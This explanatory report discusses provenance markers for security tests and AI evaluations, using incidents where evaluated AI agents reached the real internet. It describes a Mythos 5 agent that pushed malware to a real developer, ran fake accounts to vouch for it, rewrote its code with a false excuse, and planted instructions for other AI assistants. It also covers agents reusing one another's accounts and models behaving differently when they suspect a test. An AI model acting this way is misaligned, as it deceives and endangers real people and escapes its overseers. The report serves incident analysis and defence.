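Irregular already checked that its fictional names didn't match real ones, but it missed the domain in the Opus 4.7 incident. It has since said it will repeat the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. That would help with a case like Opus 4.7's. The check would have found no problem with mlflow-ui, because nobody was using the name, which is why Claude could take it.

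Some names are safe to use in tests because nobody can register them. RFC 2606, an internet standards document, reserves the endings .test, .example and .invalid, along with example.com and a few similar domains. RFC 5737 reserves three small blocks of IP addresses. If a test's fictional company has a reserved name, an agent that reaches the real internet and looks for the company won't find a real one at that name. A responder who finds the name in a file also knows that no real company owns it. The file may still not have come from a test, because manuals and tutorials use these names too, and an attacker can include one as a distraction.

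PyPI has no reserved names for testing, so an evaluator would have to reserve a name by publishing a harmless placeholder package first. If Irregular had done this for mlflow-ui, PyPI would have rejected Claude's upload. The placeholder's page, which Claude couldn't have edited, could also have listed the evaluator's name and a contact address.

A .invalid address or an openly labelled placeholder page could reveal to the model that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. The evaluator can register ordinary-looking domains instead, but a stranger can take them over if the evaluator stops paying for them. Placeholder packages may also be a problem, since PEP 541 allows PyPI to remove empty packages that only reserve a name. The evaluator would probably need PyPI's agreement to keep them, or could ask PyPI to block the names.

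Reserved names also don't protect targets that aren't in the scenario. The research model found its victim by scanning, and Mythos 5 started on another package after its first attempt. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and a placeholder would have blocked the mlflow-ui upload even with the connection open.

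## The fake pull request from a UK government test

In a test that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, an agent targeted people, whereas Claude's PyPI package mostly reached automated scanners. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project under an invented name. When a student warned that the code was malware, the agent argued with him in public.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two ranges, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and left internet access on. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because a single Mythos 5 agent carried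 out much of the activity.

### How a stranger became the target

The agents had to capture a flag on the range, but some runs on the new range had mistakenly received the old range's instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that, according to Anthropic's analysis, these instructions ruled out the intended way in. The mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since AISI says they also did so in some runs that had the information they needed.

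The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but it didn't say what they could do on the open internet. After reading the published prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

The agent in the worst run searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for a word connected with the range's theme. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the search led the agent to a developer whose email domain also appeared in the range's record of recent address lookups. The agent concluded that a machine in the range would install this developer's software, so it planned to get into the machine by adding malicious code to that software. The developer had no connection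 with AISI or the test.

AISI's researchers later asked several models whether the developer was real, and many of the answers gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common bad reason, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many programmers who use Claude keep such a file, so the models were treating an ordinary file as a test marker.

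### What the people on the thread could see

An outsider who wants to change a project on GitHub opens a pull request, a page that shows the proposed code and a public discussion of it. The project's maintainer decides whether to merge the change into the software.

The agent's pull request was titled "Fix crash by adding fallback", according to Willison's description of the technical report's main diagram. It contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, which is code that installs other malware. If the maintainer had merged the pull request, the dropper would have compromised anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded the installers.

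Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the dropper and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, describes how the agent's account, miraholt31, denied that anything was wrong and kept pressing for a merge. A second account, lbrandt-dev, which the agent also controlled, claimed to be a user of the software who had reviewed the code and supported the change. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

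As far as the published accounts show, nothing on the page mentioned AISI or a test. Demir and the maintainer still made the right decision because they judged the code rather than the people vouching for it. As with mlflow-ui, a marker should not have changed that decision, but they could have learned from it that someone could switch the sender off. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, which came when its own monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff found the pull request while investigating the alert.

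Demir's warning reached AISI's computers, because the agent read it and replied. However, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An alarm for outsiders' messages containing words like "malware" might have alerted a person to the dispute. AISI has since said it is introducing real-time monitoring.

Examining the debris also carried some risk. The agent had posted a bug report on another of the developer's projects that contained hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. Someone suspicious of the code in the report tested it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. A responder who opens an unmarked test artifact may be connecting to an agent that is still trying to break in.

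### How the agent edited its own work

GitHub projects store changes as commits, and whoever makes a commit can freely choose its message and author name. After Demir's warning, the agent replaced its commits with new ones and said the malicious code had been left over from private testing. The replacement was also malicious, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent used three versions of the malicious code, changing it each time somebody caught it.

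Anyone who arrived after a rewrite would have found Demir's accusation beside code that no longer matched it. A file hash taken from the first version wouldn't have identified the third. A test label in one of the old commits would also have disappeared from the branch, even if the agent wasn't trying to remove it. But the agent could not edit Demir's comments, and GitHub records on the page that someone has replaced a branch's history, which helps readers who know what that entry means.

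The agent's excuse resembled the research disclaimers on malicious packages. The code did come from a test, but the agent mentioned testing only to get its change merged, and Demir was right not to be reassured. The agent also posted a fake bot message, intended for the next AI assistant, saying that the pull request was approved and awaiting merge. An automated responder that trusts such a message would also be easy to fool with a fake test marker.

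In the OpenAI case, some agents had falsified records of their actions. Mythos 5's notes were also unreliable here, though perhaps without any intent to deceive. When the harness compacted the run, Mythos 5 wrote a summary that described real people as "personas". If an investigator had used that summary as a provenance record, it would have indicated a simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues corrected that wording and replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Instructions about scope would normally be in the prompt, where the model might follow them more reliably.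 But an instruction to label everything would probably work less well here than in the PyPI run, because no maintainer would merge code labelled as a test attack.

The replays also covered nine other models. Models that did not continue the attack typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. So even an agent that stops an attack may not withdraw the pull request or tell anyone what it was.

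### Accounts and keys that other agents picked up

AISI ran its agents in separate virtual machines, but they could all reach GitHub. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how agents in different runs found one another there. One set up a shared repository with rules asking the others to share solutions and not to use up their common allowance of GitHub requests. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents followed.

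OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public. A GitHub token is a string that lets software use an account without the password. According to OpenAI (2026), the model used the token while checking whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub or another update service. The token presumably came from a Mythos 5 run, since Mythos 5 was the only other model with unsanctioned actions in AISI's count.

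If AISI had labelled the token's account with the model and the run, the label would have become as misleading as a provenance tag on the code that OpenAI's agents reused. A label naming only AISI would have remained accurate. This is a reason to keep the public part of a marker short and the details in the evaluator's own records, where staff can check which run was active at the time.

Even the short label would have become unreliable once the token was public, for the same reason as with the credentials that OpenAI's agents abandoned. Responders would have had to ask AISI about each action they saw from the account.

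In about 2% of answers to AISI's question about the maintainer, the model wrongly treated its own bug report or pull request as evidence that he was part of the exercise. A later agent could easily draw the same conclusion about a maintainer if it found an official-looking test label on an earlier agent's pull request.

### Cleaning up with GitHub

AISI and GitHub removed the agents' artifacts and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected people, including developers to whom an agent had sent phishing emails. To find out how much there was to clean up, staff reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. AISI then began scanning about 40,000 older evaluation samples for similar behaviour.

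AISI detected the activity on 28 July, told OpenAI about its model's part in it on 3 August, and published its report the next day. The report left out the names of the project and the agent's accounts. This protected the people involved, but nobody else could search their own records for miraholt31 until reporters published the name. Anthropic had caused the same difficulty by withholding the name mlflow-ui. AISI could have named the accounts but not the project, though anyone who searched for the accounts might have found the project anyway.

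GitHub could remove only the material on its own site. The agent had also emailed two developers under false names and shared five files through a transfer service, so copies could remain in mailboxes and on people's computers. GPT-5.6 Sol had set up a server on the public internet with attack code meant for a machine in the range. AISI removed the server when the evaluation ended, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. If one had, its owner would have had a log entry pointing to a server that no longer existed.

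Deleting an artifact also deletes any marker on it, so a person who later follows an old link learns nothing about what was there. GitHub could help by replacing the removed page with a short notice giving the tester's name and a contact address. The agent couldn't edit this notice, and an attacker would have to deceive GitHub's staff to get one.

GitHub had already acted on some of the agents' activity without AISI's help. During the tests, it suspended one agent's account after the agent created several malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. If the account had been labelled as part of a government test, staff would have known whom to call, but they might also have been more willing to restore it. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for detecting such activity and notifying the people affected. A small evaluator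 would probably also find it harder than a government institute to get a platform's attention quickly.

### A label on the account, the commit or the message

AISI could have given the agent a GitHub account with the institute's name in the profile. That label would have stayed on the pull request through every rewrite of the code, but an agent with the account's password could have edited the profile. A registered GitHub app would be a better choice because GitHub itself puts a "bot" label beside the app's name whenever it posts. As on PyPI, the agent could still have opened its own account. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) saw a newer OpenAI model do something similar in simulation, sometimes trying again under a new identity.

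Labelling only some of an agent's accounts could also make the others more convincing. If miraholt31 had carried an AISI label and lbrandt-dev had not, lbrandt-dev would have looked like an independent person defending the test account's code. An evaluator who relies on account labels therefore has to stop the agent from creating unlabelled accounts, for example by blocking GitHub's sign-up pages. AISI now plans finer controls on what its agents can reach.

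A label on a commit would have been the easiest for the agent to lose, since it replaced its commits anyway. A harness that can read the uploads could restore the label each time, but only people who look at the project's history would see it. Users who download a finished installer normally don't look there, and they would have been the largest group of victims in this attack.

Demir would have seen a label in the pull request's description or comments, but the agent could have edited it out at any time. The agent could not have changed an email after sending it. An evaluator could route all the agent's email through a server the evaluator controls and add a contact address to each message there. The agent could avoid this by using an outside email service, unless the evaluator also blocked those services.

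A label that the agent can see may reveal the test, just as a .invalid address may. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. A visible label would make the effect of suspicion even harder to determine.

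AISI could have avoided that problem by hiding the label from the agent. The harness carried the agent's requests to GitHub, so it could have recorded each account name as the agent registered it and sent the list to GitHub during the run. GitHub could then have warned AISI as soon as anyone reported one of those accounts. Demir would have needed only GitHub's ordinary abuse-report button, and the agent could not have changed the list by rewriting its commits.

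## Research prototypes reported as new malware: PromptLock and Bootkitty

PromptLock and Bootkitty were malware that people wrote for research, and strangers found them even though no agent had escaped. The Slovak security company ESET discovered both on VirusTotal, the scanning service to which Hugging Face sent the OpenAI agents' tools, and announced each as the first of its kind. Both times, ESET suspected that the malware was a prototype, but it didn't know whose until the authors contacted it.

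### How an upload reaches an analyst

VirusTotal began as an exchange in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and get verdicts from many antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies got new malware samples. Users can also comment on a file and vote on whether it is harmful. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, premium customers may receive the files themselves, and antivirus companies can search the collection by detailed criteria.

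Uploading a file is therefore close to publishing it within the security industry. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes an alternative that keeps files inside the customer's organisation but omits antivirus verdicts. A researcher who wants VirusTotal to show whether commercial scanners would catch a prototype has to use the public service, which shares the prototype with people who look for new malware.

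Anton Cherepanov of ESET told an interviewer for the company's website that he goes through new VirusTotal uploads every day, looking for threats that are new or that scanners have missed.

### PromptLock

On 25 August 2025 Cherepanov found a program that used a language model to run a ransomware attack, in which attackers steal or encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. ESET named it PromptLock. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, he knew only that somebody had uploaded it from the United States. The next day ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware" in a post that Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reproduces.

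PromptLock came from New York University (NYU). Md Raz, a doctoral student there, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded it during final testing. The team hadn't clearly marked the program's academic origins, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

According to *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the program held instructions in plain English rather than finished attack code. It sent them to a language model on another machine. The model returned scripts in the programming language Lua, which the program ran in memory. In this way it surveyed the computer, picked out sensitive files, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note. It also held a fixed Bitcoin address and a public key for protecting the encryption keys. It could not break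 into a computer, gain higher privileges or spread to other machines.

In its first report, ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept or a work in progress. It had not seen the program in an actual attack, and the function for destroying data looked unfinished. In a press release, ESET (2025) said the program's Bitcoin address was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator, and CyberScoop and Infosecurity Magazine made the same connection. The address was probably a placeholder, since a criminal who used it would be sending the ransom to somebody else.

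The apparently unfinished destruction function was a less reliable clue. Raz and colleagues report that their destruction routine worked in 95% of runs. Splunk, another security company, also found an instruction in the program to write a secure-deletion script, which it describes in its later analysis, *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*. ESET may have examined an earlier build; if not, it based its correct conclusion partly on a mistaken observation.

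Splunk took the size of the language model, about 13 gigabytes, as a hint that PromptLock was a research prototype, since malware could hardly download that much unnoticed. But ESET had already pointed out that an attacker could run the model on a separate server. Splunk was also writing after NYU had come forward, when such hints are easier to see. Digitpatrox's *Experimental PromptLock ransomware uses AI to encrypt, steal data* counts the unusually lightweight cipher as another sign of research. The NYU team chose that cipher because small language models could write it easily, and a criminal using a small model would have the same reason to choose it.

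It isn't clear when ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says the company found out two days after its announcement, which would be 28 August, the date on the NYU paper. ESET's report has an update dated 3 September, eight days after the announcement, saying that the study's authors had been in contact. Both dates can be right if ESET heard from them on 28 August and took six days to update its page, but neither source dates the contact.

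### Who raised the false alarm

iTnews reports that ESET took the files for working ransomware made by malicious actors. That conflicts with ESET's first report, though ESET also told the press that the threat was "very real". CyberScoop opened its first story by saying that ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", and gave the company's doubts further down. So ESET's analysts had largely avoided a false alarm, and many readers of the news got one anyway.

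The Hacker News (2025) corrected its story on 3 September, and Infosecurity Magazine did so two days later. Other accounts stayed wrong for longer. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), a page in an AI incident monitor, classes the prototype as a hazard because it hadn't harmed anyone. But the page also includes a broadcaster's story dated 6 September, with an explanation that calls the ransomware an actual incident. The monitor labels its main explanations as AI-generated, and this one may have repeated the broadcaster's account.

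No major antivirus product flagged the program when the team uploaded it. Raz called the upload a "stroke of luck" because it got defenders talking about this kind of attack. Nothing suggests that the team left off a marker to get publicity, but researchers who upload an unmarked prototype may benefit from the confusion, while analysts and reporters elsewhere have to sort it out.

### Bootkitty

Nine months before PromptLock, somebody uploaded a file named bootkit.efi to VirusTotal. A bootkit is malware that starts before the operating system and can switch off the system's defences. ESET (2024) announced on 27 November that this was the first bootkit for Linux computers that start up through UEFI, the modern standard for the software built into a motherboard. It altered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to accept modules without a valid signature. It then tried to load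 two more files, which ESET hadn't found.

ESET (2024) describes a bootkit that contained several identifying marks. One unused function could draw the name Bootkitty on the screen, and another could print a list of people who may have worked on it. ESET found a GitHub profile under one of the names, but the profile showed no such project, so ESET could neither confirm nor reject the list. The bootkit also replaced the kernel's version text with "BoB13", which anyone using an infected machine could read with an ordinary command.

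The bootkit's flaws also suggested that it was not ready for use in attacks. It wrote its changes to fixed positions in the kernel without checking the kernel version, so it would crash many machines instead of taking control of them. Secure Boot, a check that lets only trusted software start, would normally reject its self-signed certificate. ESET thought the bootkit was most likely a proof of concept, but allowed that it might be an early version of malware that criminals meant to finish.

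Bootkitty and a possibly related file both contained misleading references to BlackCat, which is also a name for a ransomware gang. ESET dismissed the connection because the gang calls itself ALPHV and writes its malware in Rust, while Bootkitty was written in C. Both files had been uploaded to VirusTotal under the same submitter ID at around the same time. The shared ID suggested a link between the files but did not identify the submitter.

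On 2 December ESET added an update saying that students in Best of the Best (BoB), a South Korean cybersecurity training programme, had told the company that the bootkit was their project. They had planned to present it at a conference, and a few samples had got out beforehand.

"BoB13" therefore referred to the programme, and the 13 presumably to that year's class. It was an accidental marker in a very visible place, but it didn't help because outsiders had no reason to connect three letters with a course in Korea. If the programme's full name had appeared there instead, ESET would have known whom to ask.

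The signs of a prototype also made Bootkitty look less dangerous than it was. Cybersecurity Help's *Bootkitty UEFI bootkit targets Linux systems* (2024) reports that the firmware security company Binarly found that image files accompanying the bootkit exploited LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in how some firmware reads pictures. The exploit made the machine trust the attacker's certificate, so Secure Boot might not have stopped Bootkitty on vulnerable Acer, HP, Fujitsu and Lenovo machines.

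### Waiting for the authors

The prototypes' authors cleared up both cases by recognising their own work in what ESET published, without the help of any marker. That took five days for Bootkitty and at most eight for PromptLock, compared with the seven weeks it took for mlflow-ui's public malware entry to name Anthropic.

Both groups had good reason to speak up, because they were about to present their work and wanted credit for it. A red team working under a confidentiality agreement might keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have come forward at first, because they didn't know that their agents had got out. Publishing a find and waiting for its owner to come forward also works only for an analyst with an audience like ESET's, which a volunteer maintainer doesn't have.

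Anyone can claim to have written a piece of malware, so the responder has to check the claim. ESET worded its own attributions cautiously, writing that NYU's prototype "closely resembles" the PromptLock samples and that Bootkitty "seems to be" the students' project. The prototype described in the NYU paper uses the same language model and cipher as the samples, and the same name for a file in which the program lists its targets. ESET had published the model and cipher before the paper came out, so those two matches prove little by themselves. An author could give better proof by supplying source code that compiles into exactly the file the analyst has.

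### Whether the findings stand

After each correction, ESET said that its analysis remained valid, and it was right about what the code does. A computer infected with Bootkitty needs the same repair whether a student or an attacker wrote the program, and ESET's removal instructions didn't change. Splunk knew that PromptLock was a research project when it published six detections for it. One detects mass file deletion and another detects uploads to outside servers, and both could also catch ordinary ransomware.

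Authorship matters more for claims about what attackers are doing. In the press release, Cherepanov said the emergence of tools like PromptLock highlighted "a significant shift in the cyber threat landscape". Once NYU said it had built PromptLock, the tool was evidence that a university team could build such malware, and much weaker evidence that criminals had. LameHug, which Digitpatrox mentions, was better evidence for the shift. This malware also used a language model and was apparently the work of Russian state hackers. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported it in July. A company deciding how much to spend on defending against AI-driven ransomware should know that PromptLock, unlike LameHug, came from a laboratory.

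NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes a later Google report that covers PromptLock as a proof of concept, alongside malware that attackers had used. Labeling a prototype with its origin lets analysts keep it in their records without counting it as an attack.

### A tag on the upload or in the program

The NYU team could have posted a comment on the program's VirusTotal page, naming the laboratory and giving a contact address. The comment wouldn't have changed the file, so it wouldn't have affected the scanners' verdicts, and the team could have waited for the verdicts before posting. Cherepanov could then have looked up the university's number and called. But each VirusTotal page belongs to one exact file, so each of the seven PromptLock samples ESET listed would have needed its own comment.

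A provenance tag inside the program would have travelled with it. PromptLock was well suited to one because the program stayed the same from run to run, and only the scripts it requested changed. ESET read the English instructions from the file and would have seen a sentence beside them identifying the program's makers. The tag should not be part of the instructions. The team had worded these to look like legitimate requests, and the larger of its two models still often refused to extract the contents of private files. Telling the model about the experiment could have changed how often it refused, which would have spoiled the measurement.

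A tag in the program would not have reached the scripts. The model had instructions to write code without comments, and the program normally ran the scripts without saving them to disk. Someone who found only the damage would have had to rely on the ransom note to identify the test. The program could have added a fixed line to the note after the model wrote it. The line would not have alerted a victim, because the laboratory test had none.

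### Copies with the tag intact

Raz and colleagues write that they released no usable ransomware samples, and iTnews says the prototype doesn't work outside the laboratory. But the program, including its instructions, was on VirusTotal. Splunk's staff redirected a sample to their own language-model server and watched it send requests. Their server was too slow, so they submitted the instructions by hand, and after minor changes the resulting script encrypted files. A criminal could do the same, then insert a new Bitcoin address and leave NYU's tag in place.

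The tag would still be true, since NYU did write the program. A cryptographic signature binding the tag to the university would also stay valid on an exact copy. Attackers already use files with genuine provenance labels. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026), an analysis that Claude produced, examines a phishing kit that shows the victim a harmless PDF while a hidden program contacts a server for commands. Two of the kit's five PDFs have signed labels from OpenAI, correctly stating that ChatGPT made them.

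A responder who finds a new sample of PromptLock could compare its server and Bitcoin addresses with those in the NYU samples. Different addresses under the same tag would mean that somebody had adapted the program, and the responder should treat it as an attack. A similar comparison wouldn't work for Bootkitty, because it loads a file from a fixed location on the victim's disk. An attacker can put their own file there and use the students' bootkit unmodified.

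## Fixed text strings: the EICAR file and benchmark canaries

A criminal could put a new Bitcoin address into PromptLock and leave a university's tag in place, because the tag would cover only part of the program. The EICAR test file, which antivirus companies have used since at least 1999, doesn't have this weakness, because the whole file is the marker. AI researchers mark benchmark questions with canary strings, which look similar but have worked less well.

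### The antivirus test file

The EICAR test file is a harmless file that lets people check that their antivirus software is installed and active (AMTSO, *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing*, 2018). EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, developed the file with another research group, CARO, and antivirus companies agreed that their products would react to it as they would to a virus. Before that, most companies had their own test files, which other companies' products ignored.

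The EICAR file starts with a string of 68 printable characters that includes the readable phrase EICAR-STANDARD-ANTIVIRUS-TEST-FILE. It is also a working DOS program that prints a message containing that phrase when run. Under EICAR's rules, the string must come first, only whitespace may follow it (spaces, tabs, line breaks and an old end-of-file character), and the file may not exceed 128 characters. Most antivirus products treat the file like any other infected file but report it under an obvious name, such as "EICAR-AV-Test".

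Almost any change to the file makes most scanners ignore it. Abrams (1999) notes that most disregard the string if anything comes before it. Stevens (2020), in *mimikatz Is My New EICAR*, added the string to the end of one-pixel images, and only 6 of 55 scanners flagged the JPEG version and 7 of 58 the PNG version. When he put the string in a JPEG comment, 2 of 57 flagged it. EICAR's rules did not require scanners to flag any of these images. Broadcom's *Create a Malicious Test File (EICAR)* describes a security product that is stricter than the rules. It recognises the file by its hash, so a single added space invalidates the test.

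### Why forging it gains nothing

An exact copy of the EICAR file is harmless, and scanners will block it. If an attacker adds attack code, the file no longer meets the EICAR specification, so scanners shouldn't treat it as the test file. A scanner that still reports it as the test file raises an alarm, which the attacker wants to avoid. A forged note saying "authorised test" is more useful to an attacker, because it might persuade somebody to leave the program alone.

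A genuine EICAR file is harmless, but an intruder could have put it there to find out whether the machine's antivirus works before risking a real tool. A few scanners also flag the string inside other files, so they might report a malicious image under the test file's name. A company that automatically closes every alert with "EICAR" in the name could miss both the intruder and the malicious image.

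The agreement among antivirus companies has also weakened. DShield describes EICARgen, a program that writes the test file to disk. By convention, scanners should ignore the program and react only to the file it writes. They did for years, but many now report the program itself as a dropper.

### Attack code varies

The EICAR file works because it doesn't have to do anything, so its content can be fixed. Attack code has to suit its target, and an agent keeps rewriting it, so its content can't be agreed in advance. A marker for attack code must therefore allow other content around it, and the responder cannot learn from the marker what that content does. Scanners could instead recognise each test file by its hash, but the evaluator would have to maintain what amounts to a register, supplying a new hash every time the agent changed a byte.

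Using a string as an alarm might work better. Security companies could agree on a string meaning that a file had escaped from an offensive test. Any product that found it would block the file and show whom to call. Attackers would have little reason to copy a string that got their malware blocked. On a sealed range with no security products, the string would do nothing unless the file got out.

Security products would have to react to such a string wherever it appeared in a file, so a vandal could get an innocent file blocked by adding it. EICAR's limits on position and length prevent most such abuse. The string would also be useless in a red-team exercise against live defences, because products would react to it and the company wouldn't learn whether they could detect the attack itself. And an agent that noticed its files being blocked would have a reason to remove the string.

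### Canaries in benchmarks

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, that can include the questions later used to test them. A model that has memorised the answers scores high without having the skill. In 2022 the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, tried to prevent this with a canary string. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each BIG-bench task contains a GUID, a long identifier that should be unique.

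Before training, a developer can leave out any document that contains the string. After training, anyone can ask the model for the string. If the model produces it, the training data must have included it.

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) likens the BIG-bench canary to the EICAR string and to GTUBE, a similar string for testing spam filters. The comparison is fair as far as the text goes, but antivirus products check for the EICAR string automatically, whereas a canary does nothing unless a developer decides to look for it.

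Other benchmarks adopted the idea. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many built their own string around BIG-bench's, so that a developer who filtered for the original would catch theirs too. People also put BIG-bench's string in blog posts about AI evaluations. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, has its own canary. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents real-world tasks on a command line, also embeds one. Hacking agents work on the command line too, though Terminal-Bench isn't specifically a hacking benchmark.

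### How well developers honour them

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench canary. A model could have learned the string from a blog post without being trained on any test questions, but GPT-4's base model was evidently trained on some of the tasks too. According to jmason.ie, it perfectly recalled large portions of code from 4 of the 19 tasks tested.

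Google chooses to filter its training data by the text of benchmark questions rather than by canaries. The post argues that this is weaker because it misses benchmarks Google didn't think of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the canary. The commenter may well be right about keeping test questions out of training data. If so, a major developer has a good reason to ignore the canary string.

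Anthropic does filter on canaries. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, the company says it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench or Alignment Research Center canary, and in some cases whole collections of related documents. The model can still recite the BIG-bench canary, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* could not determine from Anthropic's public statements how this happened. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that unusual formatting let some test documents through its filters. A line break in the middle of a canary could have done this, though Anthropic doesn't say it did.

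The system card also describes material from AIME, a mathematics competition, that stayed in the training data, including rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models. On one problem, Opus 4.5 worked out a wrong fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, then gave the correct answer, 237, apparently from memory. Anthropic suggests attaching canaries to models' answers as well as to the tests. Otherwise, anyone who rephrases a question or writes out a solution creates a new text without a canary.

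Canaries also don't stop a developer who wants to cheat, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. They work only if the people who train models know about the strings and choose to act on them.

### What a canary proves about a file

A responder who finds the BIG-bench canary in a suspicious file can't assume the file came from a test. Somebody may have copied the string from a blog post, or a model may have written it from memory. An attacker could also get it from the web or a chatbot.

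*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, has a similar problem with its canary. The same string appears in the benchmark's public repository and on every question in an unpublished part of the test, so a model that recites it may have been trained only on the public repository. The paper says that recitation would show a leak of the private questions only if the model's developer had never had access to the repository, which would be hard to establish. A separate string for the private questions would have avoided the ambiguity. An evaluator could likewise use a new string for each test run and not publish it beforehand.

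Benchmark canaries also mark text that the evaluator wrote, whereas a responder usually finds something that the agent made. If Irregular had put a canary in the fictional company's setup instructions, Claude would have had no reason to copy it into the mlflow-ui package. To mark that package, Irregular would have had to put the string in something Claude would reuse, such as the package's name.

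### A marked script in an agent's hands

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a 40-line Python script to use in an attack. The first line is a comment containing the string EVAL-TEST-7c1e9b04, and the second line prints the same string when the program starts. A responder later finds what the agent produced from the script.

| What the agent did | String in the comment | String the program prints |
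|---|---|---|
| Copied the whole script | Readable | Readable |
| Pasted lines 12 to 30 into another program | Gone | Gone |
| Compiled the script | Gone | Usually still readable |
| Encrypted the script | Hidden without the key | Hidden without the key |
| Rewrote the script | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent |

The printed string survives compiling because the program needs it to run. But an agent tidying the code might delete the print statement as useless, and an agent trying to stay hidden would certainly delete it.

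The agent may also change the string slightly. *AgentFairBench* deals with this by searching for approximate copies as well as exact ones. It slides a window of the string's length across the text and scores each position:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

The example string has 18 characters. If the agent changes one of them, the score is 1 − 1/18, or about 94%, so the copy is easy to recognise. If the agent shortens the string to TEST-7c1e9b04, the score falls to about 72%. A string from a different run, EVAL-TEST-93d0a6f2, scores 56% because the first ten characters are the same. A threshold low enough to catch badly damaged copies would therefore confuse one run with another. A longer random part would reduce this risk. Approximate matching can't identify an excerpt that leaves the string out.

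The string can also get lost when the harness compacts a long run into a summary. An agent that rewrites the script from the summary can reproduce the string only if the summary includes it. Summaries normally describe what a script does and can easily leave out an identifier in a comment.

If the string is missing, the responder learns very little. Suppose half of all suspicious finds during a company's red-team exercise come from the test, only one in five test files still has its string, and 1% of attacks carry a forged one. The formula for an unmarked find then gives about a 45% chance that it came from the test, barely less than the 50% the responder started with.

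### What the string tells the model

If a stranger can read a marker, the agent usually can too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of the prompt for a task designed to tempt a model into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

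peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line is much more explicit than a random identifier in a comment. Cheating on a task also isn't the same as attacking a stranger's computer. Still, a label that hardly affected one model had a large effect on its successor, so an evaluator can't assume that a marker that was harmless in last year's tests is harmless now.

Newer Anthropic models often suspect that a task is an alignment test even when nothing labels it as one. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking tasks, the older Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though when they asked it afterwards about the task's purpose, it described the task as an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

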